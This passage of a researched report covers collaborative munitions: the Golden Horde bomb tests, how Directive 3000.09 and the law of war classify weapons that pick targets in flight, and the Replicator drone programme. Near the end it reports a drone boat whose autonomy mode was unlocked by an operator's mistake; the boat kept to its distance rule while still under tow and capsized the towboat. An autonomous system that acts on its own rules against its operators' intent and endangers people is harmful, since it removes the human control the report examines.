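Striking together gives defenders less time to react. Sending a second bomb some time after the first lets the second change targets if the first succeeds, but something has to report that success. John James, a spokesman for the laboratory, told Trimble that either the first weapon or the one behind it could send that message. A seeker that only detects jammers could not reliably confirm a hit, because a jammer stops transmitting whether it is destroyed or switched off.

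### December 2020: the right targets, the wrong place

On 15 December 2020, an F-16 fighter released two of the modified bombs. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first collaborative weapon technologies* (2021) reports that they established communication with each other and detected a GPS jammer. Their software checked the preloaded rules and determined that the jammer wasn't the highest-priority target. The bombs then jointly selected the two highest-priority targets.

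The bombs hit neither target. Someone had loaded the wrong software, so the new target locations never reached the bombs' navigation systems. Both bombs flew to a failsafe location instead.

According to the laboratory, the fault was inside each bomb, between the new electronics and the navigation system. Some press reports misplace it, including Scott's *AFRL completes first Golden Horde collaborative weapon demonstration*, which says that targeting updates couldn't pass between the weapons. The bombs had already agreed on their targets, so they must have been able to communicate.

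Steven Stockbridge, the programme's principal investigator, said he was "very pleased" with the test. It was a fair result for the radio and the ranking software, but as an attack it showed nothing new, since an ordinary bomb can also fly to a preloaded location.

The failsafe worked, which matters for human control. When the target location the bombs had chosen did not reach their navigation systems, the bombs defaulted to one that people had picked in advance. This was an easy case, though, because the navigation systems received no new location. If the faulty software had sent a wrong one, the bombs might have followed it.

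### February 2021: four bombs and a pop-up target

The team corrected the software and tested it on the bomb's hardware in simulation before flying again. On 19 February 2021, the team dropped four bombs. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration* (2021), the bombs identified a "pop-up target", one that appears during the mission. They then followed their rules, assigned themselves to several targets and struck them at coordinated times.

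Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that the Air Force didn't say what the targets were. The pop-up target was probably a jammer that someone switched on after the bombs had left the aircraft, because a jammer is the only kind of target the bombs' seekers are known to detect, and no ground station joined their network until the third test.

The laboratory's wording also doesn't make clear whether a bomb hit the pop-up target. The software may have ranked it below the others and not attacked it, as with the jammer in December. Either outcome would have been correct if it followed the planner's rules, but only an attack on the pop-up target would show the bombs striking something they had found themselves.

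### May 2021: six bombs and a message from the ground

In the last test, on 25 May 2021, two F-16s released six bombs over White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, four from one aircraft and two from the other. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021) describes three new objectives.

The first was a larger radio network linking six bombs and a ground station. The second was an in-flight target update, a message from outside the group that directs released weapons to a new target. The ground station sent the bombs a new high-priority target, and they accepted it.

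The third was to have two bombs strike one target at the same time. Two others struck separate targets at coordinated times. Georgia Tech's timing software handled both arrangements without changes, which suggests its engineers hadn't written it for a single pattern of attack. Eglin Air Force Base's *Golden Horde completes final test flight* reports that the weapons struck every planned target, so the remaining two of the six bombs presumably hit theirs as well.

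The update let people influence the attack after release. It's unclear who at the ground station chose the new target, or whether the message named a particular bomb. The laboratory says the message directs "the swarm" to act, so the software probably chose which bombs to send.

The laboratory presented the ground station as a link to Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors and weapons across the services. One message on a test range shows that the bombs could receive an update, but not that a distant headquarters could find a new target, approve it and get the message through in the few minutes before impact.

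| | 15 December 2020 | 19 February 2021 | 25 May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Planners, before the flight | Loaded the rules, the plays and a failsafe location | Loaded the rules and the plays | Loaded the mission objectives, the rules and the plays |
| Pilots | Released the bombs | Released the bombs | Released the bombs from two aircraft at once |
| Ground station | None in the network | None in the network | Sent a new high-priority target |
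| The bombs' software | Ranked a jammer below other targets and picked two | Identified a pop-up target, assigned the bombs and timed the strikes | Selected plays, accepted the update and timed the strikes |
| Result | Both bombs hit the failsafe location | The bombs struck several targets | The bombs struck all planned targets |

None of the accounts describes the pilots choosing targets, or one bomb taking over the target of another that had dropped out, although reassignment after losses was one of the main reasons for the programme. That September, Sprague (2021) wrote in *AFRL, Defense Innovation Unit launch new phase of Golden Horde Vanguard program* that the bombs had also flown in formation to counter air defences. The laboratory's three earlier announcements don't mention this.

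### How a bomb can be "semi-autonomous" with nobody involved

The laboratory called the bombs "semi-autonomous", but also said they could respond to changes "without real-time human intervention". Sprague writes in a single paragraph that the weapons operate "without human control" and that they engage only what a human operator has selected.

These statements are compatible because they refer to different times. People select the targets before the flight, and the bombs then divide the targets among themselves with no one involved. The third test is also consistent with the phrase about intervention, because the bombs could accept a message from the ground but didn't need one to continue.

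The laboratory, however, gave two different explanations of "semi-autonomous". In January 2021 it said the weapons were semi-autonomous because they follow predefined rules and run only approved plays. In the later fact sheet, it said the term meant that they engage only "targets or specific target groups" that a person selected during mission planning. The second explanation is close to the Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon.

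Suppose an approved play has the bombs attack any jammer inside a certain area. That satisfies the first explanation, but it satisfies the second only if "any jammer in this area" counts as a specific target group. If it does, a planner can select a jammer without knowing that it exists. Otherwise, the bombs may attack only objects that somebody has already identified.

The pop-up target in the February test raised this problem, and the laboratory hasn't published the rules that applied. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported after the first test that the bombs wouldn't find targets outside the criteria they were given. That's reassuring only if the criteria are narrow. The War Zone's *The Age Of Swarming Air-Launched Munitions Has Officially Begun* pointed out that the same technology could eventually let an aircraft launch weapons into a general area without anyone identifying a specific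 target first. Whether a bomb that switches targets is still carrying out the crew's decision also depends on how broad the target group is.

### The decoys the Air Force left out

Golden Horde was originally meant to include a second weapon, the Miniature Air-Launched Decoy, a small jet-powered vehicle that confuses or jams air defences so that other aircraft can get through. Defense Daily reports that SARA received a $100 million contract for the bombs and Georgia Tech's applied research arm $85 million for the decoys. The Air Force planned to fly the two together against simulated targets in autumn 2021.

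By September 2020 the decoy was in doubt. Brigadier General Heath Collins, Genatempo's successor, said he was continuing with the bombs partly because engineers had already modified many of them. In March 2021 the laboratory announced that it had cancelled both the decoy's own flight demonstration and the joint one.

Leaving out the decoys removed the harder part of the experiment. All three tests used one type of bomb, so the software could treat the bombs as interchangeable. With decoys, it would also have had to decide which vehicle should jam and which should strike, and start the jamming before the bombs came within range of the defences. A jet-powered decoy can stay in the air longer than a glide bomb, so the two would have had different limits on timing.

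The Air Force laboratory said in its first announcement that it did not intend to field the technology on the Small Diameter Bomb, which served only as a testbed. Collins explained that he didn't want to "modify thousands of weapons with new radios" and preferred to have the radios installed on the production line.

### Colosseum: testing in simulation first

After the third test, the Air Force moved most of the work into a simulation environment called Colosseum. General Arnold Bunch, who headed Air Force Materiel Command, said the drops had provided a technical baseline for computer models, and that further experiments would be virtual before open-air testing resumed. He also says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Despite Golden Horde Success, USAF Not Ready to Make Technology Program* that Golden Horde won't become a program of record, the Pentagon's term for a formally funded acquisition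 program, though parts of it might go into other weapons.

Will Roper, who had run the Perdix tests and later headed Air Force acquisition, also backed the turn to simulation. According to SIGNAL Magazine's *Networked Munitions Take Flight*, he told the service in autumn 2020 to adopt digital methods, and the laboratory changed its approach.

Colosseum lets engineers test an algorithm in three stages. They first run it against simulated weapons and targets, then connect real hardware, such as a processor or radio, to the simulation. Finally, they fly it on a cheap drone that stands in for the weapon and can land afterwards. Janes reports that the laboratory's commander, Heather Pringle, wanted to compare rival algorithms and radios this way.

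The first contest, Protovision, began in 2021 with eight entrants. Sprague lists the Georgia Tech Research Institute, a government team and six companies, including L3Harris, Lockheed Martin and Shield AI. The organisers planned to hold a competition every quarter and fly the winning entries on drones in 2022.

Testers can simulate thousands of attacks, including ones in which half the bombs are lost, which would be far too expensive with real weapons. Simulation would not necessarily have prevented the December failure, because it can show that the right software works but not that someone has loaded it into the bomb.

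In November 2022, Kristen Baldwin, a senior Air Force technology official, said Golden Horde was "coming to closure". Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that lessons from Golden Horde would go to Colosseum and to Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a programme for uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside crewed fighters. Baldwin hoped engineers would design the ability to work together into future weapons "from the start".

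### Which weapons took up the idea

The clearest successor in 2026 is the Family of Affordable Mass Missiles (FAMM), the Air Force's plan for cheap cruise missiles that fighters, bombers and cargo aircraft would carry. The budget text quoted in The Aviationist's *Rusty Dagger Extended Range Attack Munition Tested from F-16* (2026) calls for demonstrations of "networked datalinks" and "collaborative autonomy behaviors". *How the Air Force's Family of Affordable Mass Missiles Is Transforming Defense* (Host, 2026) reports that both main versions will have weapon-to-weapon communications.

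FAMM also revives the idea behind Gray Wolf, a new low-cost cruise missile that can cooperate with others. The Air Force wants about 28,000 missiles over five years. In July 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements with Anduril, CoAspire and Zone 5. Military Times' *US Air Force turns to cheaper cruise missiles* (2026) explains that the agreements aren't orders and the missiles still have to complete testing.

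Anduril has made the most specific claim about cooperation. *Barracuda-500 Selected to Move Forward* (ASDNews, March 2025) reported that the company planned to launch several Barracuda-500 missiles at once and have them communicate in flight. In July 2026, Anduril said its tests had included "Networked Collaborative Autonomy flights", according to The War Zone's *USAF Plans To Buy 28,000 Low-Cost Cruise Missiles In Five Years*. The laboratory used almost the same phrase for Golden Horde, but the phrase alone doesn't show that the missiles exchanged targets. Anduril may have developed its software separately, since it wasn't among the eight entrants in Protovision.

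The Marine Corps is buying a weapon with similar features, the Red Wolf missile from L3Harris, which also made Golden Horde's radio. L3Harris (2025) advertises the missile as capable of "in-flight collaboration and re-targeting" and also mentions swarming. In January 2026 the company won an $86.2 million award to develop and build Red Wolf for the Marines' attack helicopters, with delivery due by late fiscal 2027 (The Aviationist, 2026).

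Red Wolf shares a supplier with Golden Horde but isn't its direct descendant. The War Zone's *'Wolf Pack' Of Modular Mini Cruise Missiles Unveiled By L3Harris* (2025) traces Red Wolf to a secret project of the Strategic Capabilities Office, which was also behind Perdix. Development began in 2020, before the first Golden Horde bomb fell. L3Harris (2026) counts 52 test flights of its launched effects vehicles before the Marines' selection, but that total doesn't show how many vehicles flew together or whether one gave another a new target.

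## Whether a bomb that changes targets in flight still follows the crew's decision

A Golden Horde bomb could leave the aircraft assigned to one target and fly to another. The Air Force Research Laboratory still called the bombs semi-autonomous, because they obeyed rules that a planner had loaded and ran only plays that people had approved. Step by step, the reasoning behind that label is roughly this:

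1. People chose the area, the types of target and the priorities.
2. The weapon can choose only within those limits.
3. Choosing within an approved set is carrying out a decision, not making one.
4. A bomb that changes targets in flight is therefore still carrying out the crew's decision.

The argument that a bomb still follows the crew's decision after changing targets in flight works when the bomb switches between targets that someone has already picked, but it is much weaker when nobody knew about the new target at release.

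### Who chose the targets

Planners did load the limits for Golden Horde, so the first premise is partly true. But a planner who writes "any air defence radar in this valley" has chosen a kind of object rather than a particular one. The enemy decides how many radars, if any, are in the valley. A programmer also had to define which signals count as a radar.

A defender of the argument can reply that commanders have always attacked things they couldn't see. An artillery officer who shells a wood doesn't know which soldiers are in it, and the shells don't choose them. But the officer did choose the wood, while a bomb that turns towards a radar six kilometres away may hit a place that nobody chose or even looked at.

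The premise also refers to "people", but the conclusion to "the crew". In the Golden Horde tests, planners wrote the rules and pilots released the bombs. A pilot who knows the rules arguably adopts them by releasing the weapon, just as a pilot who drops an ordinary bomb adopts the coordinates someone else supplied. If the pilot has never seen the rules, the bomb follows the planners' decision rather than the crew's.

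### Whether the limits hold

The software applies the rules to sensor readings, which may differ from what is on the ground. Golden Horde's seekers detected GPS jammers, and some lorry drivers carry cheap jammers to stop their employers tracking them. If the rules allowed an attack on any jammer in the area, the software could follow every rule and still send a bomb to a lorry.

Any weapon can go wrong without taking over the planner's authority, whether a broken fin sends a missile into a house or a bomb misidentifies a lorry as a military jammer. But the example shows that writing the limits isn't enough to make the second premise true. Someone also has to test whether the weapon stays within them in realistic conditions.

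The current version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires such tests. Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which is a particular risk when several weapons react to one another. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must end the attack or get further input from an operator.

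This may not always happen. GAO, the congressional audit office, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, though that can also be a sign of careful work.

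The survey covered only ten projects, some at an early stage, and it doesn't show that any collaborative munition has poor safeguards. But if preset limits are the main way humans control a weapon, its managers should know whether anyone will keep checking those limits.

### Carrying out a decision or making one

The third premise is the most doubtful. Suppose a captain tells a sergeant to attack one of two bridges, whichever is easier to reach. The sergeant picks the bridge, but the captain has made the important decision. If the captain instead says "attack anything worthwhile in this valley", the sergeant makes that decision. In both cases the sergeant chooses within an approved set, but the second order leaves more for the sergeant to decide.

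The best reply is that the bomb's software applies a rule that people wrote beforehand, whereas a sergeant weighs reasons and might surprise the captain. On this view, whoever wrote the rule has already decided what will happen in every situation it covers.

That is a good reason to hold the planner responsible, but it assumes the planner made decisions about situations they never considered. If a valley has ten places where a radar might or might not appear, there are 1,024 (2^10) possible combinations. A planner can write one rule for all of them after thinking about only three or four. The software will produce an answer for the other thousand or so, but no person has judged whether those answers are good.

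Scholars disagree about whether people must make that judgement each time. Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that people have a duty not to let a machine use lethal force unless a human judges in each case whether that force is legitimate. Schmitt and Thurnher, specialists in military law, argued in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013) that the law doesn't forbid autonomous weapons as a class. In their view, people still exercise judgement when they program a weapon and decide where and when to launch it.

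Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that if a machine's choices are truly its own, it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander for them, and pointless to blame the machine. He had much more independent machines in mind, so his argument has little force here. Golden Horde's software followed fixed rules, and a planner who wrote a reckless rule would be an obvious person to blame.

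Asaro's demand is harder to dismiss, because a planner can be responsible for an attack without having judged it. But if "every case" means every object a weapon hits, his standard could also rule out some weapons that armed forces have used for decades.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but its glossary doesn't define "appropriate". Its position is not Asaro's, nor quite that of Schmitt and Thurnher. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original directive in 2012, has published a commentary on the current text (Scharre 2023).

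The directive doesn't require a human "in the loop". Before the 2023 revision, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the phrase never appeared in Pentagon policy. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons either. Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

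Its two main categories depend on whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select its own targets, and it counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it.

The category matters because most autonomous weapons, unlike semi-autonomous ones, need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Some defensive weapons that an operator supervises are exempt, such as those that protect a base from a sudden missile attack. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

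The Golden Horde bombs probably wouldn't have needed this review even if officials had called them autonomous. Under the current definitions, testing a weapon doesn't count as fielding it, and formal development begins only after engineers finish maturing the technology. The Air Force had no plan to field these bombs. The "autonomous" label would matter a great deal for a missile that uses the same ideas and is meant for service.

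Outsiders may not find out which label such a missile gets. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department couldn't comment on the review process for any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

The definitions may also change soon. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline was 3 September, but no replacement appears to be public, so the 2023 version is still the best guide to the Pentagon's categories.

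### How broad a target group can be

The laboratory left open whether "any jammer in this area" could be a specific target group. The 2023 glossary strongly suggests that it couldn't. It defines a specific target group as a "discrete group", such as a particular formation of tanks or a particular flotilla. A general class of targets doesn't qualify, nor does a specific type, such as one model of tank. Adding "in this area" narrows the search, but "any jammer" still describes a type of target rather than a particular group.

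The Golden Horde flights took place under the 2012 version, so the 2023 glossary doesn't show how officials classified the bombs at the time. It does show how they should classify a similar weapon under the 2023 text. The following orders go from narrow to broad:

| Order | Has a person selected the target? |
|---|---|
| "The radar at these coordinates" | Yes, as an individual target |
| "The 12 trucks now on this road" | Yes, as a particular formation |
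| "The air defence battery we saw here this morning" | Probably, even if some of its vehicles are hidden |
| "Any truck of this model within ten kilometres" | No, this is a type |
| "Any military vehicle in the valley" | No, this is a general class |

A target group is only a description if it can gain members that no person has considered. Suppose a valley contains one radar when the bombs leave the aircraft. At that moment, "the radar at these coordinates" and "any radar in the valley" refer to the same object. If the enemy drives in a second radar a minute later, that radar will fit the second description even though nobody selected it.

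This test is harder to apply when a formation gains vehicles after the operator selects it. If a thirteenth army truck joins the column of 12, treating it as outside the selected group seems pedantic, but the distinction is vital if the new vehicle is a bus full of refugees. The directive doesn't explain how to treat vehicles that join later. The cautious answer is to count only the vehicles the operator saw, unless someone checks the new one.

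### Three attacks with four bombs

Suppose a crew picks four targets in a valley: a command post, a fuel depot and two rocket launchers. A fighter releases four identical bombs, A to D, one for each target. Bomb A is heading for the command post and bomb B for the depot.

Wind pushes bomb A off course, so it can no longer reach the command post. It can still reach the depot, and bomb B can reach the post, so the software swaps their targets.

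The crew chose both targets, and each still receives one bomb. The software decided only which bomb went to which target, and the directive expressly allows a semi-autonomous weapon to rank selected targets and time its attack. If bomb B had a much larger warhead and there was a clinic beside the command post, the swap would put the clinic in greater danger, and the crew would need to have approved that pairing as well.

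**A bomb attacks a new radar.** An air defence radar that nobody had seen switches on 90 seconds after release. The planner's rules allow attacks on any air defence radar in the valley and rank radars above fuel depots, so the software sends bomb B to the radar and the depot survives.

The planner approved the type of target and the pilot released the bombs, but neither picked this radar. The directive defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group for engagement. By that definition, the weapon selected the target. People remain responsible for that selection because the planner wrote the rule and a commander chose to use it.

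The bomb would count as semi-autonomous if the radar belonged to a particular air defence battery that the crew had already selected as a group. Otherwise, it counts as autonomous, even on missions where it only swaps targets. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously.

**A ground station orders an attack.** This time the radar stays off, and the station sends the bombs the coordinates of a third rocket launcher, much as the Air Force Research Laboratory did with a new target in May 2021. The software picks bomb B as the best placed and redirects it from the depot to the launcher.

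The sender, or the officer whose order the sender is passing on, chose the launcher as the target. Because a person made that choice, the weapon is still semi-autonomous, but it isn't following the crew's decision. The crew released bomb B to destroy the depot and may not know until later that someone else used it for another purpose.

If the sender gave only a description, such as "attack launchers in the east of the valley", the software would again select the target.

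| | Swapped targets | New radar | Ground station's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Approved the rule for swaps | Approved the type, area and priority | Approved the rule for accepting updates |
| Pilot | Named the targets with the rest of the crew | Released the bombs without knowing about the radar | Released the bombs at other targets |
| Sender | None | None | Chose the launcher |
| Weapon | Matched bombs to targets | Selected the radar | Picked which bomb to send |
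| Who made the target decision | The crew | The weapon | The sender |
| Category in the 2023 directive | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous | Semi-autonomous |

Software may also influence the person sending the message, much as the Firestorm program's recommendations could influence operators at Project Convergence. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues for treating the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system itself. That would make it harder to call an attack human-controlled just because a person sent the last message.

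Losing contact raises the same question for armed drones. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms not select new targets by themselves when communications failed. The 2023 version omits that sentence from the corresponding paragraph, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has much the same effect. To count as semi-autonomous, the CODE aircraft that continued their simulated attacks out of contact would have had to keep to targets that a person had already selected. If an armed version attacked a target that appeared later, it would count as autonomous under the directive.

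### How an ordinary homing missile compares

Fire-and-forget missiles also attack without help from the crew, and some lock on to a target only after launch. Defenders of collaborative weapons can fairly ask how a bomb that picks a radar in flight is different.

The directive classes these missiles as semi-autonomous only if the crew uses tactics that make it as likely as possible that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only the targets the operator selected. A warship travelling at 30 knots can move about 4.6 kilometres in the five minutes a missile might take to reach it. If the seeker searches a strip only two kilometres wide, the warship may have left that strip and a fishing boat may have entered it.

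The crew of an ordinary missile can't be certain what it will hit either. But they have a particular ship in mind and a plan for hitting it, so if the missile hits the fishing boat instead, it has failed to do what they intended. A collaborative bomb that attacks a radar nobody had seen is working as designed, even though nobody had that radar in mind.

This comparison supports the swap much better than it supports an attack on a target no one had selected. People who accept a missile that finds a selected ship by itself have little reason to object when two bombs exchange selected targets.

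### When civilians arrive after release

The law of war places duties on people, and Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, applies its main rules on precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and they may not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The treaty also requires that an attack be stopped if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive.

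The United States has signed the protocol but never ratified it, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* states that the rules on attacks bind people, not weapons, and that a weapon doesn't have to make legal judgements. A planner therefore can't leave those judgements to the software. Someone who writes a rule for attacking unseen radars has to consider the civilians who might be near any of them.

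The time between release and impact makes this difficult. If the bombs glide for four minutes, a bus travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 3.3 kilometres in that time, so a crew that checks the 500 metres around the command post before release can't rule out a bus being there at impact.

If an ordinary guided bomb has no radio link, the crew can do nothing once the bus appears. The crew's legal duties apply mainly before release, when it has to estimate how likely civilians are to arrive. Four minutes may be acceptable over an empty desert road at night but may not be beside a market at noon.

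A radio link could let someone at the ground station protect the people on the bus. If that person sees the bus in time and can redirect the bomb to open ground, they should. But someone has to be watching, and the weapon has to accept the new command. The laboratory didn't report a test in which someone called off an attack.

The bombs couldn't have detected the bus, because a seeker that detects jammers doesn't detect people. If the bombs attacked a newly discovered radar, the planner would have to rely on limits set in advance, such as excluding villages and main roads from the area. The farther the bombs can travel to a new target, the more places the planner has to check.

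Whoever sends a bomb a new target in flight is deciding on an attack, and has the same duty as the crew to verify the target and weigh the harm. If the update redirects the bomb from a fuel depot to a launcher, the crew may have watched the depot for an hour without learning who is standing beside the launcher. The crew is also unlikely to be able to make these checks for the sender if it never sees the message.

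The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, recommended new limits in its 2021 position on autonomous weapons. It is concerned about weapons that strike when sensor data match a general "target profile", so the user doesn't know exactly what, when or where they will strike. This concern applies to the attack on the new radar.

The ICRC wanted states to prohibit such weapons only if people can't adequately predict their effects or if they target people. For the rest, it recommended limiting their targets to objects that are military by nature, restricting the area and duration of an attack, keeping the weapons away from civilians, and making sure a person can supervise and intervene. A four-minute attack on military radars in an empty desert could meet most of these conditions, but nobody could intervene without a working link.

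### The Pentagon's promise and its plans

The Pentagon's public statements are stricter than its directive. In June 2026 an official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg report. A weapon that attacked the new radar by itself would contradict that statement, although the directive would allow it after senior review.

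Bloomberg found that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing the new version. A new chapter on the future describes possible "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of war may require fully autonomous systems. The document also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" but doesn't include the ethical guidelines it calls for.

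Critics disagree about how much the directive needs to change. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability problems of autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions.

If the Pentagon extended "specific target group" to cover one type of target within a marked area, the bomb that attacked the new radar would count as semi-autonomous. It would no longer need senior review, even though its software would be the same and nobody would have chosen the radar.

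## Replicator and the software meant to run thousands of drones

In August 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, announced a Pentagon initiative called Replicator. It was to field "multiple thousands" of uncrewed vehicles within 18 to 24 months, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment*. That was far more vehicles than any US swarm trial had used, and they were due by August 2025 at the latest.

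The vehicles were to be attritable, meaning cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them. Hicks wanted them to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and people. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) explains that many cheap vehicles would be harder for an enemy to wipe out than a few expensive ones, and that the enemy might have to use a costly interceptor against each, as with LOCUST.

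None of this requires the vehicles to coordinate, since a thousand drones flown by a thousand pilots would also use up interceptors. The Congressional Research Service says Replicator could lead to swarming, but expects that swarming would need further advances in artificial intelligence or networking.

### What had arrived by August 2025

Replicator had delivered hundreds of drones by the deadline, not thousands. On 21 August 2025, T.S. Allen, who had directed its first phase, told a Brookings Institution seminar that it had delivered "hundreds of drones to warfighters" and that "thousands more" were coming off the assembly line. MeriTalk reported this as major progress. Five months later, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the Pentagon had fielded "only hundreds", citing one former defence official. Its report links to the same seminar, so both accounts probably rely on the same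 source.

The larger counts include drones that companies were still building. The original goal was to field thousands, so drones on order in August 2025 didn't count towards it. The name also causes confusion, because a second phase, Replicator 2, buys defences against small drones. Outsiders can't easily check the total because the Pentagon has kept some of the systems secret. Its inspector general announced an investigation of Replicator in July 2024, which was still under way in January 2026.

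Price probably contributed to the shortfall. The Pentagon asked to move $300 million from other accounts, received $200 million for the 2024 fiscal year and requested another $500 million for 2025. Reuters reported that some of the drone boats cost as much as a few million dollars each. At $2 million apiece, a hundred boats would cost $200 million, a fifth of the $1 billion total.

Allen said Replicator had gone "from zero to one", which he considered the goal. He estimated that the armed forces needed about ten times what it had delivered. If it had delivered 500 drones, for example, they would need 5,000, roughly the number Hicks had promised.

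### The drones came before the software

The Pentagon bought the vehicles separately from the software meant to make them work together. The vehicles included Switchblade 600 and ALTIUS 600 loitering munitions, two small scouting drones, an underwater vehicle and uncrewed boats. The first units had trained on Replicator systems and begun using them by August 2024, according to Defense Daily's *First Units Using Initial Replicator Systems Now* (2024).

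The Defense Innovation Unit, which had helped look for companies to build Perdix, announced the main software contracts only that November, nine months before the deadline. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon unveils winners of Replicator software contracts* describes two efforts:

- Autonomous Collaborative Teaming (ACT) was to coordinate "hundreds or thousands" of vehicles in the air, on land and at sea. The contracts went to Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero.
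- Opportunistic, Resilient & Innovative Expeditionary Network Topology (ORIENT) was to keep the vehicles in contact with their commanders and one another. The contracts went to Viasat, Aalyria, Higher Ground and IoT/AI.

A drone can fly without either. The Defense Innovation Unit acknowledged that the vehicles were useful alone or in swarms of one type, but thought they would be most effective in mixed teams.

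ORIENT also had to cover much longer distances than earlier trials. The mock town at Fort Campbell was about 300 metres across, while the ORIENT call was for technology that could connect vehicles "across great distances at sea" (DiNardo, 2024, *DIU seeks unmanned solutions to solve swarming network challenges at sea*). Aalyria said the software would join long-distance links to local mesh networks like the one RISE used.

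L3Harris (2024) said its prototype would operate "hundreds – or even thousands" of vehicles at once. Anduril said its software would coordinate thousands without reliable communications or satellite navigation, according to ASDNews' *DIU Selects Anduril to Enable Collaborative Autonomy for Replicator Systems* (2024). Both companies were describing what the Pentagon had hired them to build, not the results of a test.

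### How one order reaches several makes of drone

Suppose a commander has drones from four makers and wants to find a missile launcher on an island. The software has three jobs:

1. **Put the order into a common format.** "Search the north of the island" has to mean the same thing to every drone. One make may accept the outline of an area, while another needs a list of waypoints. If the commander sets an altitude of 150 metres above the ground and one drone reads it as 150 metres above sea level, that drone could fly into a 200-metre hill.
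2. **Divide the work.** The software needs to know each drone's speed, range, sensors and weapons. It can then send a long-range scout to the far coast and hold the armed drones back.
3. **Share data over broken links.** A drone behind a hill may find the launcher but have no contact with the commander. It passes the report to a neighbour, which stores it and sends it on when a link returns.

A common data format saves a great deal of work. Without one, each pair of makes that exchanges data needs its own translator, so four makes need up to six translators and ten need up to 45. With a common format, ten makes need only ten translators, one each. The drawback is that the format can carry only the information its designers thought to include.

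In March 2024, seven months after Hicks's announcement, DSIAC, a Pentagon information centre, was still looking for standards and protocols that could go into "a future government design". *What open architectures, standards, and communication protocols exist* (2024) asked companies and universities for them.

Late data can cause as much trouble as lost data. If a report of a launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour takes four minutes to arrive, the launcher will have moved about 2.7 kilometres. The message therefore has to include the time of the sighting, so that the software can widen the search instead of sending a weapon to the launcher's old position.

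A broken link can also split the group in two. Each half may send a drone to the launcher, or each may leave it to the other half. If both send scouts, the duplication wastes some battery power, but if both send munitions, the extra one can't be recovered after it strikes.

### Why a thousand mixed drones are harder than a hundred identical ones

In a group of identical drones, any nearby drone can replace one that fails, but in a mixed group the nearest drone may have the wrong camera or too little range. If only 20 drones out of a thousand can jam radar, losing those 20 could end the mission, even though losing 20 scouts would hardly matter.

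Faults also become more frequent as the number of drones grows. If one drone in a hundred develops a fault each hour, the operators of a hundred drones have to deal with one fault an hour, but with a thousand drones they have to deal with one every six minutes. Each make of drone may also need a different remedy.

The engineers also have many more combinations to test. Five makes of drone can form 26 different mixed groups, and a software update from one maker could disrupt a group that worked the week before. The OFFSET swarms also contained several types of vehicle, but a single team assembled each swarm and could rewrite a tactic within two hours. Replicator's suppliers are often competitors and may not want to share their code.

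### Two accidents with drone boats

In two Navy tests in summer 2025, drone boats had problems partly because their onboard systems and another company's software failed to work together.

The first accident happened off California in June, as support vessels towed BlackSea Technologies drone boats out to sea. Some of the boats ran L3Harris software. Katrina Manson describes the accident in her book *Project Maven*, quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). An operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that unlocked one boat's autonomy mode. In that mode, the boat had to stay 80 metres from every other object, but it was still tied to the vessel towing it. The drone boat sped off, swerved from side to side and capsized the towboat, throwing the captain into the water. Another crew rescued him.

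The software seems to have followed a rule that was generally sensible but didn't fit this situation. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made each boat display its mode clearly. L3Harris replied that the operator didn't work for the company and that its software had controlled vehicles from different manufacturers.

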